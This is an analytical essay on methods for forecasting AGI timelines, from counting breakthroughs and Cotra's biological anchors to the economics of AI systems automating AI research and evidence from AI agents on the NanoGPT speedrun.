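Forecasters use the history of machine learning in two main ways. Some count past advances, guess how many more are needed, and work out how long those will take at the past rate. Others ignore individual advances and extend trends in algorithmic progress, the price of computing, and how much companies spend on it. The main weakness of the first method is the guess, since a list of past advances doesn't show how many remain. The second method avoids that guess, but any error in a trend's yearly rate compounds. The best-known forecast of the second kind, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, used a rate of algorithmic progress that now looks far too low.

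Most of these forecasts are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI will arrive. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters define both terms in different ways, so their dates are only roughly comparable.

### The Median Group's model

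The Median Group built its list of insights for a model of the first kind, which Epoch AI describes in a review of AI timelines. The group took discoveries that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the data since 1945. The user then guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, expressing the guess as a probability distribution. A user without a detailed view can choose a Pareto distribution, whose long tail leaves a large chance that most of the insights are still undiscovered. The model extends the line and calculates the probability that researchers will have every necessary insight by a given year.

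Epoch AI gives the result as a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100. The probability doesn't reach 50 per cent until after the year 3000.

These figures seem to come from the history of insights, but that history has very little effect on them. Suppose insights arrived at a constant rate r from 1945 to 2018, when the group published its first version. Researchers would then have found 73r of them. If p is the share already found, the total is 73r/p and the number remaining is 73r(1 − p)/p. At rate r, finding the rest takes

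t = 73(1 − p)/p years

The rate has cancelled out. A list of 50 insights gives the same date as a list of 500, provided that both grew steadily over the same period. (Insights from before 1945 would lengthen the wait somewhat, because they add to the number found without changing the rate.) What matters is the guess:

| Share of insights found by 2018 | Years still needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2022 |
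| 80% | 18 | 2036 |
| 50% | 73 | 2091 |
| 20% | 292 | 2310 |
| 10% | 657 | 2675 |

The same algebra nearly reproduces the published forecast. If the total number of insights follows a Pareto distribution with a very long tail, where the chance that the total is more than x times the number already found is x^(−0.23), then the probability of finding them all within t years of 2018 is 1 − (1 + t/73)^(−0.23).

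| Year | Share that researchers must already have found in 2018 | Probability from the formula | Probability in Epoch AI's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86% | 3% | 4% |
| 2050 | 70% | 8% | 8% |
| 2060 | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| 2100 | 47% | 16% | 15% |

The exponent 0.23 is the one that best matches Epoch AI's figures, so the close fit does not test the model. But the fit does mean that one number describing the user's guess can produce the whole forecast. The list of insights contributes only the assumption that progress is linear.

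Epoch AI notes that this assumption could be too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. It would also take a long time to check. If insights of this size follow a Poisson process and arrive about once a year on average, 37 per cent of years will have none and 26 per cent will have two or more, so a single unusual year would be almost no evidence that the rate had changed.

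Epoch AI's staff rated five forecasting models by how likely their assumptions and methods were to be roughly right. The Median Group's model received 3 per cent of the total weight, and Cotra's model received half.

### If two more breakthroughs are needed

A forecaster can avoid the Median Group's very wide range by counting only large breakthroughs and assuming that a small number remain. The two large breakthroughs between 2012 and 2023 give a rate of 0.18 a year, which implies an average wait of 5.5 years for one more and 11 years for two.

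The median wait for two is shorter. On the Poisson model, the probability that fewer than two have arrived after t years is

e^(−λt)(1 + λt)

This probability falls to one half when λt is 1.68, which takes just over nine years at a rate of 0.18 a year. The mean wait is longer because a few very long waits raise it. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of breakthroughs.

| Breakthroughs still needed | Mean wait | Median wait | 80 per cent range |
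|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 years | 4 years | 0.6 to 13 years |
| 2 | 11 years | 9 years | 3 to 21 years |
| 5 | 27.5 years | 26 years | 13 to 44 years |
| 10 | 55 years | 53 years | 34 to 78 years |

If one person thinks that one breakthrough is missing and another thinks that ten are, their forecasts would therefore differ by about half a century even with identical data. The rate is also very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for two events in 11 years implies a mean wait for two more of anywhere from about 3 to 90 years. Researchers can narrow that interval by improving the catalogue and waiting for more events, but they have no comparable way to measure how many breakthroughs remain, because the missing ones have not been found.

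The calculation also assumes that AGI arrives as soon as the last breakthrough does. This allows far too little time if the forecaster dates breakthroughs by when the idea first appeared, because attention and the mixture of experts each took more than two decades to affect the best models. If the forecaster instead dates them by when they reached the best models, some of the ideas that seem to be missing may already be published.

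### Counting years without success

Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model treats AI research since 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, as a series of failed attempts to build AGI, so it doesn't need a list of breakthroughs. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures at 1/(n + 2). With one attempt a year and 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success in the following year is 1 in 66, and the chance of at least one success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/81, or about 20 per cent.

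Laplace's rule oddly implies that the field's founders should have given themselves a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. Davidson therefore used more general rules that allow a lower starting probability. If the first-year chance was 1 in 100, the probability of success in the 16 years to 2036 falls to 9 per cent, and if it was 1 in 1,000, it falls to 1.5 per cent. The result also depends on whether an attempt is defined as a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work or some amount of computing.

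Epoch AI's review puts this model's output at 6 per cent by 2030, 11 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2100. Epoch's staff rated the model the best of those that rely on broad historical rates. It accounts better than a count of insights does for how little anyone can learn from the early record. But a forecaster who uses it has to ignore everything about AI in 2020 except that it wasn't AGI.

### Biological anchors

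Forecasters who extend trends usually need an estimate of how much compute AGI would take, and the human brain is the obvious comparison. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, traces this approach to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. All three based their predictions on the number of operations a brain performs each second.

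Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains how Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model comparable to a brain. She first estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much training compute a neural network would need to reach that level with 2020 methods. She reduced this requirement over time to allow for algorithmic progress, then compared it with the compute a developer could afford, which rises as computing gets cheaper, the economy grows and companies put more of their money into AI.

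In simplified form, AGI becomes affordable in the first year when

C × A ≥ R

R is the training compute that AGI would need with 2020 methods, C is the compute a developer can afford, and A is the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020. Effective compute is C × A. If C grows by a factor of c each year and A by a factor of a, effective compute reaches R log(R/C₀)/log(ca) years after 2020, where C₀ is the compute a developer could afford in 2020.

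Cotra estimated R, the computation required for transformative AI, by taking a weighted average of estimates based on several biological "anchors", including the computation in a human lifetime and in all of evolution. According to Epoch AI, these estimates range from 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² FLOP at the high end of the evolution anchor. The combined forecast gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

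The history of algorithms enters the model only through A, and Cotra said she had spent less time on A than on any other main part of the model. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reproduces her reasoning. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. They had also reported a halving time of 13 months, over a 21-year period, for software that solves a type of optimisation problem. The other systematic study she knew of, by Grace in 2013, covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. A colleague told Cotra that its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

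Cotra then chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's. She argued that researchers had been able to work directly on image classification and the other benchmarks, but couldn't do the same for the compute required by a transformative model that didn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before its total compute requirement halved. Her final rate was about 30 per cent a year, which halves the required compute every 2.6 years. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust in the opposite direction.

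She also distinguished this steady progress from a breakthrough that makes a previously impossible training run feasible. An average of past efficiency gains does not indicate how likely such a breakthrough is.

### What the low rate did to Cotra's dates

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's model, and in a 2023 successor by Davidson, with Epoch AI's later data. Alexander reports that both models were fairly close on spending and on the price of computing. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they assumed to be 30 per cent a year and Epoch AI put at 200 per cent, or a tripling each year. They also ignored the growing length of training runs, which made a smaller difference.

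Together these errors led Cotra and Davidson to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold growth. That growth combines a 3.6-fold rise in actual compute (the matching number is a coincidence) with a threefold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the forecast and Epoch AI's figure.

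Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. Using the simplified formula, with 2020 as the starting point and R/C₀ equal to 10¹², one can see what each correction does:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic progress, without Cotra's adjustment | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
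| Threefold algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Threefold algorithmic progress and faster growth in compute | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

These aren't Cotra's own dates, because her model uses a wide range of requirements and a more complicated account of spending. But the table gives a fair idea of the relative size of the errors. Her decision to slow the rate added about four years to the forecast, and relying on the AlexNet study added about five more. A tenfold error in R moves the date by less than two years at her rates, so the long arguments about which biological anchor made sense mattered less than they seemed to.

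Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, and the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Davidson's model also includes AI speeding up AI research, which Cotra's report left out, so the new date isn't a correction of her forecast.

Alexander blames the choice of benchmark. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and Erdil and Besiroglu found that measured progress is much slower on easy targets than on hard ones. Data may also be part of the explanation. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same ImageNet photographs, so their result could not include gains from better training data. Patel and Han later found that model recipes for small language models improved 1.24-fold a year, slightly less than Cotra's 1.3, while data improved 1.51-fold. Cotra's rate was therefore not unreasonable for changes in model design alone, but a forecast of capabilities needs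 to include everything that makes training more productive.

AGI has not arrived, so 2030 is not a known answer that Cotra missed. Alexander is judging her median by the dates that forecasters currently favour. Some of those forecasters also use effective-compute models, so their agreement with a corrected effective-compute model is weaker evidence for it.

The threefold rate may also be the wrong correction for her model. R is the compute needed with 2020 methods, so A should include only gains over 2020 methods. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, which is close to threefold, includes the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, a switch developers had already made by 2020. Adding that gain to a forecast that starts from Transformers counts it twice. The Chinchilla rebalancing and reasoning training came after 2020, so they belong in A.

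### Averaging away the uncertainty

Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of dates as early as the current median. According to Alexander, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had identified the reason a few years earlier. The model used single fixed values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, when it should have used distributions that could change over time. The final range therefore left out all the uncertainty about whether algorithms would improve by 30 or 200 per cent a year. The blogger Nostalgebraist had made a similar point, warning that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. He was mainly worried about Moore's law and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

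*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the method itself. It compares the report to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses in the hope that their errors partly cancel. This can work well. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by a factor of four or five, rather than the 32 it would be if every error went the same way. But the method fails when one of the guesses has no real connection to the answer. The article's example is the evolution anchor, which adds up the computation done by all the animals in evolutionary history. Nematode worms account for over 90 per cent of it, and it is hard to see how their computation is related to the amount needed to train an AI.

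Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the estimate. The article responds that if a process produces absurd extremes, its middle estimates also deserve less trust.

Errors in a growth rate compound over time, unlike errors in an ordinary factor in a Fermi estimate. Neither side says much about this more damaging difference. If a guess at the brain's computation is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the final requirement is wrong by the same factor. Cotra's annual algorithmic factor was also too low by a factor of about 2.3, which becomes an error of more than 4,000-fold after ten years. A growth rate therefore needs much more careful evidence than the other inputs, but Cotra's received the least.

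### Did progress need a new idea?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expected a paradigm change to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. No amount of money could have built a working aeroplane in 1900, but building one was routine twenty years later, and extrapolating engine efficiency would not have predicted the change. If AGI is similar, it is a mistake to treat new ideas as a steady multiplier on compute. Epoch AI similarly thinks that models with very late AGI dates mostly correspond to futures where AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen.

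Alexander thinks the record since 2020 favours Cotra on this point. Scaling laws have mostly held, and most of the improvement came from larger training runs and measurable gains in efficiency, with no new paradigm. He sees only two real changes of pace: one in the growth of training runs around 2010, which Cotra already knew about, and one in 2024, when developers learned to improve answers by using more compute while a model is running. He considers the second too small to overturn the method.

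*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats that second change, running models for longer, as a point for Yudkowsky. Each earlier numbered GPT generation used about 100 times more training compute than the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. If progress continued anyway, a good part of it must have come from something other than scaling up training. The article argues that although running models for longer doesn't feel like as big a change as the move from recurrent networks to Transformers, it still altered the relationship between compute and performance that Cotra was relying on.

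A commenter on the article defends Cotra, arguing that longer reasoning gave the field about two years of progress almost for free but can't be scaled as pretraining was, because each answer soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter also thinks that reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pretraining, and made fast gains partly because developers had been using almost none of it. If this is right, reasoning provided a one-time gain, and most later progress will still follow the older trend.

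The disagreement is partly about what counts as a breakthrough. If an estimated tenfold gain on some tests counts, progress after 2020 needed at least one new idea, and people who said that scaling alone would not be enough were partly right. But scaling has so far succeeded without a new paradigm on the scale of the aeroplane. The evidence also doesn't show what will happen next, because many of the things that scaling achieved may have been easier than those that remain.

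A forecaster who expects a new paradigm need not expect it to arrive late. Yudkowsky argued that many people were looking for better methods, so if existing ones would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, somebody would probably find a replacement first. AGI could come early because deep learning worked quickly or because something else overtook it. This argument has held up better than his expectation of a new paradigm. It also fits Cotra's original report if her calculation is read as a bound, meaning a date by which existing methods would probably be enough, because an unexpected invention could then only bring AGI forward. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* distinguishes bounding the date from pinpointing it, and disputes the impression that Cotra assumed transformative AI would come from modern machine learning.

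The bound holds only if existing methods could reach AGI given enough compute. If they can't, the forecaster must again guess how many ideas are missing.

### From a fixed rate to a modelled one

Later models in this line still use effective compute but no longer assume that algorithms improve at a fixed rate. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE model took their compute requirement from biological anchors and added the effect of AI systems automating AI research. The project's current model descends from them. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, had already dropped the biological part and used his own estimates of the compute AGI would need.

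Cotra could take the past rate of algorithmic progress, adjust it and use the result as her forecast. If a model instead treats progress as a result of research, the forecaster has to use the historical record to estimate how much improvement a given amount of research has produced, and then predict how much research there will be.

Alexander reports that the project's members also guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development only once it could do tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. This threshold is easier to check against current systems than an estimate of the brain's computation, although he warns that performance on measured tasks doesn't translate perfectly into real work.

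### Does the trend depend on growing compute?

A trend is more practical to forecast from than a count of breakthroughs because the measured total already includes every innovation that helped. The forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the Transformer is one breakthrough or three, or name what is still missing. However, the average rate of progress can hide how unevenly the gains arrived.

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, an average of 2.1-fold a year. Extrapolating that rate gives a gain of about 40-fold over the next five years. Without the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, however, the average is only 1.09-fold a year, or about 1.5-fold over five years. On the Poisson model, there is a 40 per cent chance that five years will pass without another breakthrough as large as those two. The 40-fold forecast might therefore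 be a reasonable average across many possible futures but badly wrong in most of them.

This example treats each gain as arriving all at once, but the Transformer's gain grew with the size of training runs, which creates a different problem for anyone extending the trend. In Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs rises by 63 per cent a year while training compute grows about 4.1-fold. If the advantage is a power of compute, the exponent is ln 1.63/ln 4.1, or about 0.35. When compute grows more slowly, so does the advantage:

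| Yearly growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute if the 63 per cent gain is independent | Growth in effective compute if the gain depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 6.7-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| None | 1.6-fold | None |

Both assumptions fit the past equally well because compute grew fast the whole time. After ten years of twofold growth, their forecasts would differ by a factor of about 12. A forecaster who multiplies a compute trend by a separate algorithmic trend, as in the first column of results, will therefore be too optimistic about a period when chips, electricity or money run short.

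Better data is one reason to expect progress to continue even if training runs stop growing. Ten more years at Patel and Han's rate of 1.51-fold a year would produce a gain of about 60-fold, though the benefit may be smaller in large models than in the very small ones they tested. The supply of better data also depends partly on compute, because developers make much of their synthetic data with large models. If the largest models stopped growing, gains from better data would probably slow too, but only after smaller models had caught up.

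Undiscovered methods are harder to assess. If one change of architecture gave the Transformer a steeper scaling slope than the LSTM, another could produce a slope steeper than the Transformer's, and thousands of well-funded researchers may well find it. Such a method would help immediately at the scale of existing training runs. If compute then stopped growing, only the further gains from the steeper slope would be lost. But slower growth in compute would also make such a method harder to find. The possibility of such a method is a good reason to widen a forecast in the optimistic direction, but it doesn't justify extending the old rate unchanged, since that rate came from different inventions.

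The period after GPT-4 is the nearest thing to a test so far. Capabilities kept improving quickly although training compute grew more slowly, which is evidence against the view that progress depends entirely on larger training runs. It is weaker evidence that progress needs no additional compute of any kind, since reasoning models use far more of it to answer each question. A clearer test would compare methods from different years with a good Transformer from 2023, using a fixed training budget and counting the compute used to run the model. If required compute kept falling at the old rate in that comparison while the largest training runs stopped growing, the case for extending the trend would be strong.

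## Does the past record apply when AI systems do the research?

People made nearly all the advances in the historical record, and for most of the period it covers, they published their results. AI systems now do part of the research at the leading laboratories, and those laboratories reveal less of what they find than they used to.

The record could still be useful because it gives some idea of how much efficiency improves for a given amount of research. If AI systems can do the research, a forecaster can ask whether better AI would speed up progress enough to keep it accelerating. The answer depends heavily on the size of that improvement, and estimates of it from the record are poor.

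### Returns to research effort

That number is the returns to research effort, r. Epoch AI defines r so that doubling cumulative effort, meaning all the research done so far, multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Doubling the effort therefore doubles efficiency if r is 1, quadruples it if r is 2, and raises it by only 41 per cent if r is 0.5.

Suppose AI systems do all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research they do in a month. But each doubling also takes more research than the last.

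Start with 100 units of past effort. If r is 2, the first doubling of efficiency takes 41 more units and the second takes 59. The AI systems work twice as fast during the second doubling, so it takes only 71 per cent as long as the first. If r is 0.5, the first doubling takes 300 more units and the second takes 1,200. That is four times the work at twice the speed, so the second doubling takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

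| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 2 | Time if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 96 months |

Growth can therefore accelerate when r is above 1, but it slows down when r is below 1, even though AI systems do all the work. The last column shows that automating research isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion, though the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

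Tom Cunningham and eight other economists make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026. They study self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They also warn that an acceleration can start and then stop. Suppose a training run divides its compute equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by 90% makes the whole run about 1.8 times as efficient as before, but further improvements to it can't make the run more than twice as efficient.

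### Estimating r from past progress

If efficiency equals cumulative effort to the power r, then r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and his co-authors use Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that efficiency roughly triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. This gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary.

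Both growth rates are uncertain. Measuring effort properly would require weighting researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers by their shares of spending, which the laboratories don't publish. Anson Ho's personal best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 if effort still tripled. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

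The larger problem is that some of the measured gain came from bigger training runs. Suppose efficiency seems to triple each year, but a factor of 1.63 comes from the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM growing with scale. Research then contributed only a 1.84-fold gain (3/1.63), and r falls from 1 to 0.56. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues more simply that if progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, r should be half as large. AI systems improving themselves on a fixed stock of chips couldn't count on larger runs, so the lower r applies to them. Forethought otherwise expects rapid acceleration, but accepts that this dependence on larger runs could very plausibly prevent it.

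The correction may go too far, though. Researchers may have favoured methods that work best in large runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. With fixed compute, they would have had more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Cunningham and his co-authors think rapid self-improvement might still be possible if research shifted towards such methods. We can't tell from the historical record whether they are right, because compute grew throughout.

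### How much of the research AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Work counts as led by Claude at AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in over 90 per cent of the work, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

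Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check, and Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research and development would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast.

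The true speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, since people have to check what it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that AI makes the company's research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast.

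OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Like Anthropic's index, the claim is about who does the work, so it can't be converted directly into a rate of algorithmic progress.

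Choosing what to work on may matter more than doing the work. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an Anthropic comparison of AI and human decisions about research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic still wrote "We are not there yet" about AI that designs its own successor without help.

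### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and his co-authors made a rough calculation using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They estimated that raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 per cent more training compute, and assumed that a 15 per cent gain in efficiency would have the same effect. If r is 1, that gain takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI useful enough to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

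They then estimated the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

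The threshold depends on r, however, and they had only a weak reason to set it at 1. Putting other values into their formula gives quite different thresholds:

| Assumption about past efficiency gains | r | Increase in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year, half of it (on a logarithmic scale) from larger training runs | 0.5 | 31% |
| Threefold a year, all from research | 1 | 15% |
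| Tenfold a year, all from research | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough to reverse the conclusion. But if AI makes Anthropic's research less than twice as fast, as its August report says, the gain is at most about 4 per cent a point, and the feedback would be too weak under all three assumptions.

This is an average over a year and a half of models, so the latest points may be worth more than the first ones, and the economists think the benefit is increasing. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The feedback was probably below the threshold in mid-2026, but by an unknown margin.

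*Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more compute and more AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and friction, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential. The worked example above assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. If they mostly try the same ideas, progress could slow down even if r is above 1 for human researchers.

### What AI agents have found

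The NanoGPT speedrun is useful for comparing agents with people because both try to speed up the same training program. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that contestants set between May 2024 and March 2026. The official history lists an AI agent together with a human for four of them. Two improved the low-level code that runs on the chips. Another changed some connections in the network and how work was distributed among the chips. The fourth changed the learning-rate schedule and began training on shorter texts. The agent behind it, Station, also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

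METR judged that all four ideas were shallow or moderate and that all directly used or adapted existing methods. None was comparable to Muon, the optimizer that a human contestant invented for the speedrun. But METR notes that the four look much like recent human entries, so they don't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. They also don't show how much the human partners contributed or how many failed attempts came first.

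Applying and tuning known methods can achieve a lot. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate changes improved the speedrun about 21-fold, and deeper changes multiplied that by only about 1.5, for a total of 31-fold. An agent that never had an original idea could therefore speed up research considerably for a while. Someone has to invent methods before such an agent can apply them, though. A third of the records since early 2025 used newly invented ideas, compared with one of the first 20.

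AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs automatically, is a better-known case. METR mentions that it sped up a kernel, a low-level program that carries out calculations on a graphics chip. Like most other hardware optimisations, a faster kernel has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. The possible speedup is also limited, since a kernel already running at half the chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

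In July 2026, METR (2026) tested agents working alone on the speedrun, starting from a record set in March. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human is better value than the agent. Interviews with two leading contestants suggested that a 1 per cent speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but the highest horizon was only about $3,000, which would buy a speedup of about 1.2 per cent at the human rate. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the best models' changes.

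Those agents made easy gains at first and then almost none. Newer models seem to keep making progress for longer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun devoted to optimizers, with some runs lasting up to eight days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists Anthropic's Fable 5 first, with 81.7 per cent of the measured gap closed, followed by Opus 5 with 53.6 per cent. Fable 5's score fell from 3,010 after 24 hours to 2,726 at the end (lower is better). This is good evidence that agents can make sustained progress on a well-defined problem, but the scores don't show whether they invented methods or combined known ones.

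### Does discovery need more compute?

Millions of AI systems doing research would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10 per cent.

How much this limits discovery depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while experimental compute stays fixed. If researchers and compute contribute equally and their effects multiply, effective effort rises by the square root of 100, or tenfold. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the chips are already fully used, effective effort doesn't rise at all. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories can substitute between researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

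Small experiments have sometimes produced useful innovations, which is some reason for optimism about AI systems doing research with limited compute. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and the Muon optimizer came from a contest with tiny models before the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. However, small experiments are least reliable for innovations whose benefits depend on scale, and these include the ones with the largest known gains. Better reasoning might help AI systems predict which ideas will work in large runs, but they would probably still need some large runs to check their predictions.

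Improving data may be easier to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that many past improvements to pretraining data are the kind that automated researchers could simply test. An agent could filter the same web pages in a hundred ways, train a small model on each version and keep the version whose model scores best. After 2019, small models gained more from better data than from better model recipes, so automating this work could speed up an important part of progress. The tests still take compute, and the best data for a small model may be too narrow for a large one.

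Forethought argues that training data would also become harder to improve once AI passes human level. Developers now filter human writing, pay experts for demonstrations and build exercises from existing software. An AI that surpassed those experts would have to produce better examples itself. It would also have less training material on its own inventions than on the Transformer, which people have explained and implemented a huge number of times.

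Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration, because they make every stage harder by a similar amount. If each step took 50 per cent longer, the doublings in the r = 2 column would take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, still getting shorter. This reasoning holds if the slowdown stays constant. But if each generation of data is harder to improve than the last, the effect is the same as lowering r, and the acceleration could stop.

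### A record that outsiders can't see

Secrecy makes it harder to tell which of these accounts is right. Stanford HAI found that, for several of the largest systems, the leading laboratories no longer disclose the model and dataset sizes that outsiders need to calculate training compute. Without training compute figures, outsiders cannot calculate efficiency reliably. Cunningham and his co-authors say that such data has been scarce since 2024.

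Secrecy could also change r. When laboratories published freely, each could build on the others' discoveries. If two laboratories now spend a year separately finding the same method, the field has used twice the effort for one improvement, so its measured returns fall even though its researchers are as productive as before. An r estimated from the open period may therefore be too high for a single laboratory working alone.

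Research done by AI systems may also be harder to track through publications. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If their improvements are mostly small changes to private code, few will appear in papers, and a catalogue of publications could show innovation slowing even while efficiency rises quickly.

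Laboratories have begun to publish other evidence, such as productivity surveys and Anthropic's index. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated, and proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. Cunningham and his co-authors also want laboratories to report the share of technical advances that AI produces. They suggest experiments that give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, to learn how far compute limits discovery. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
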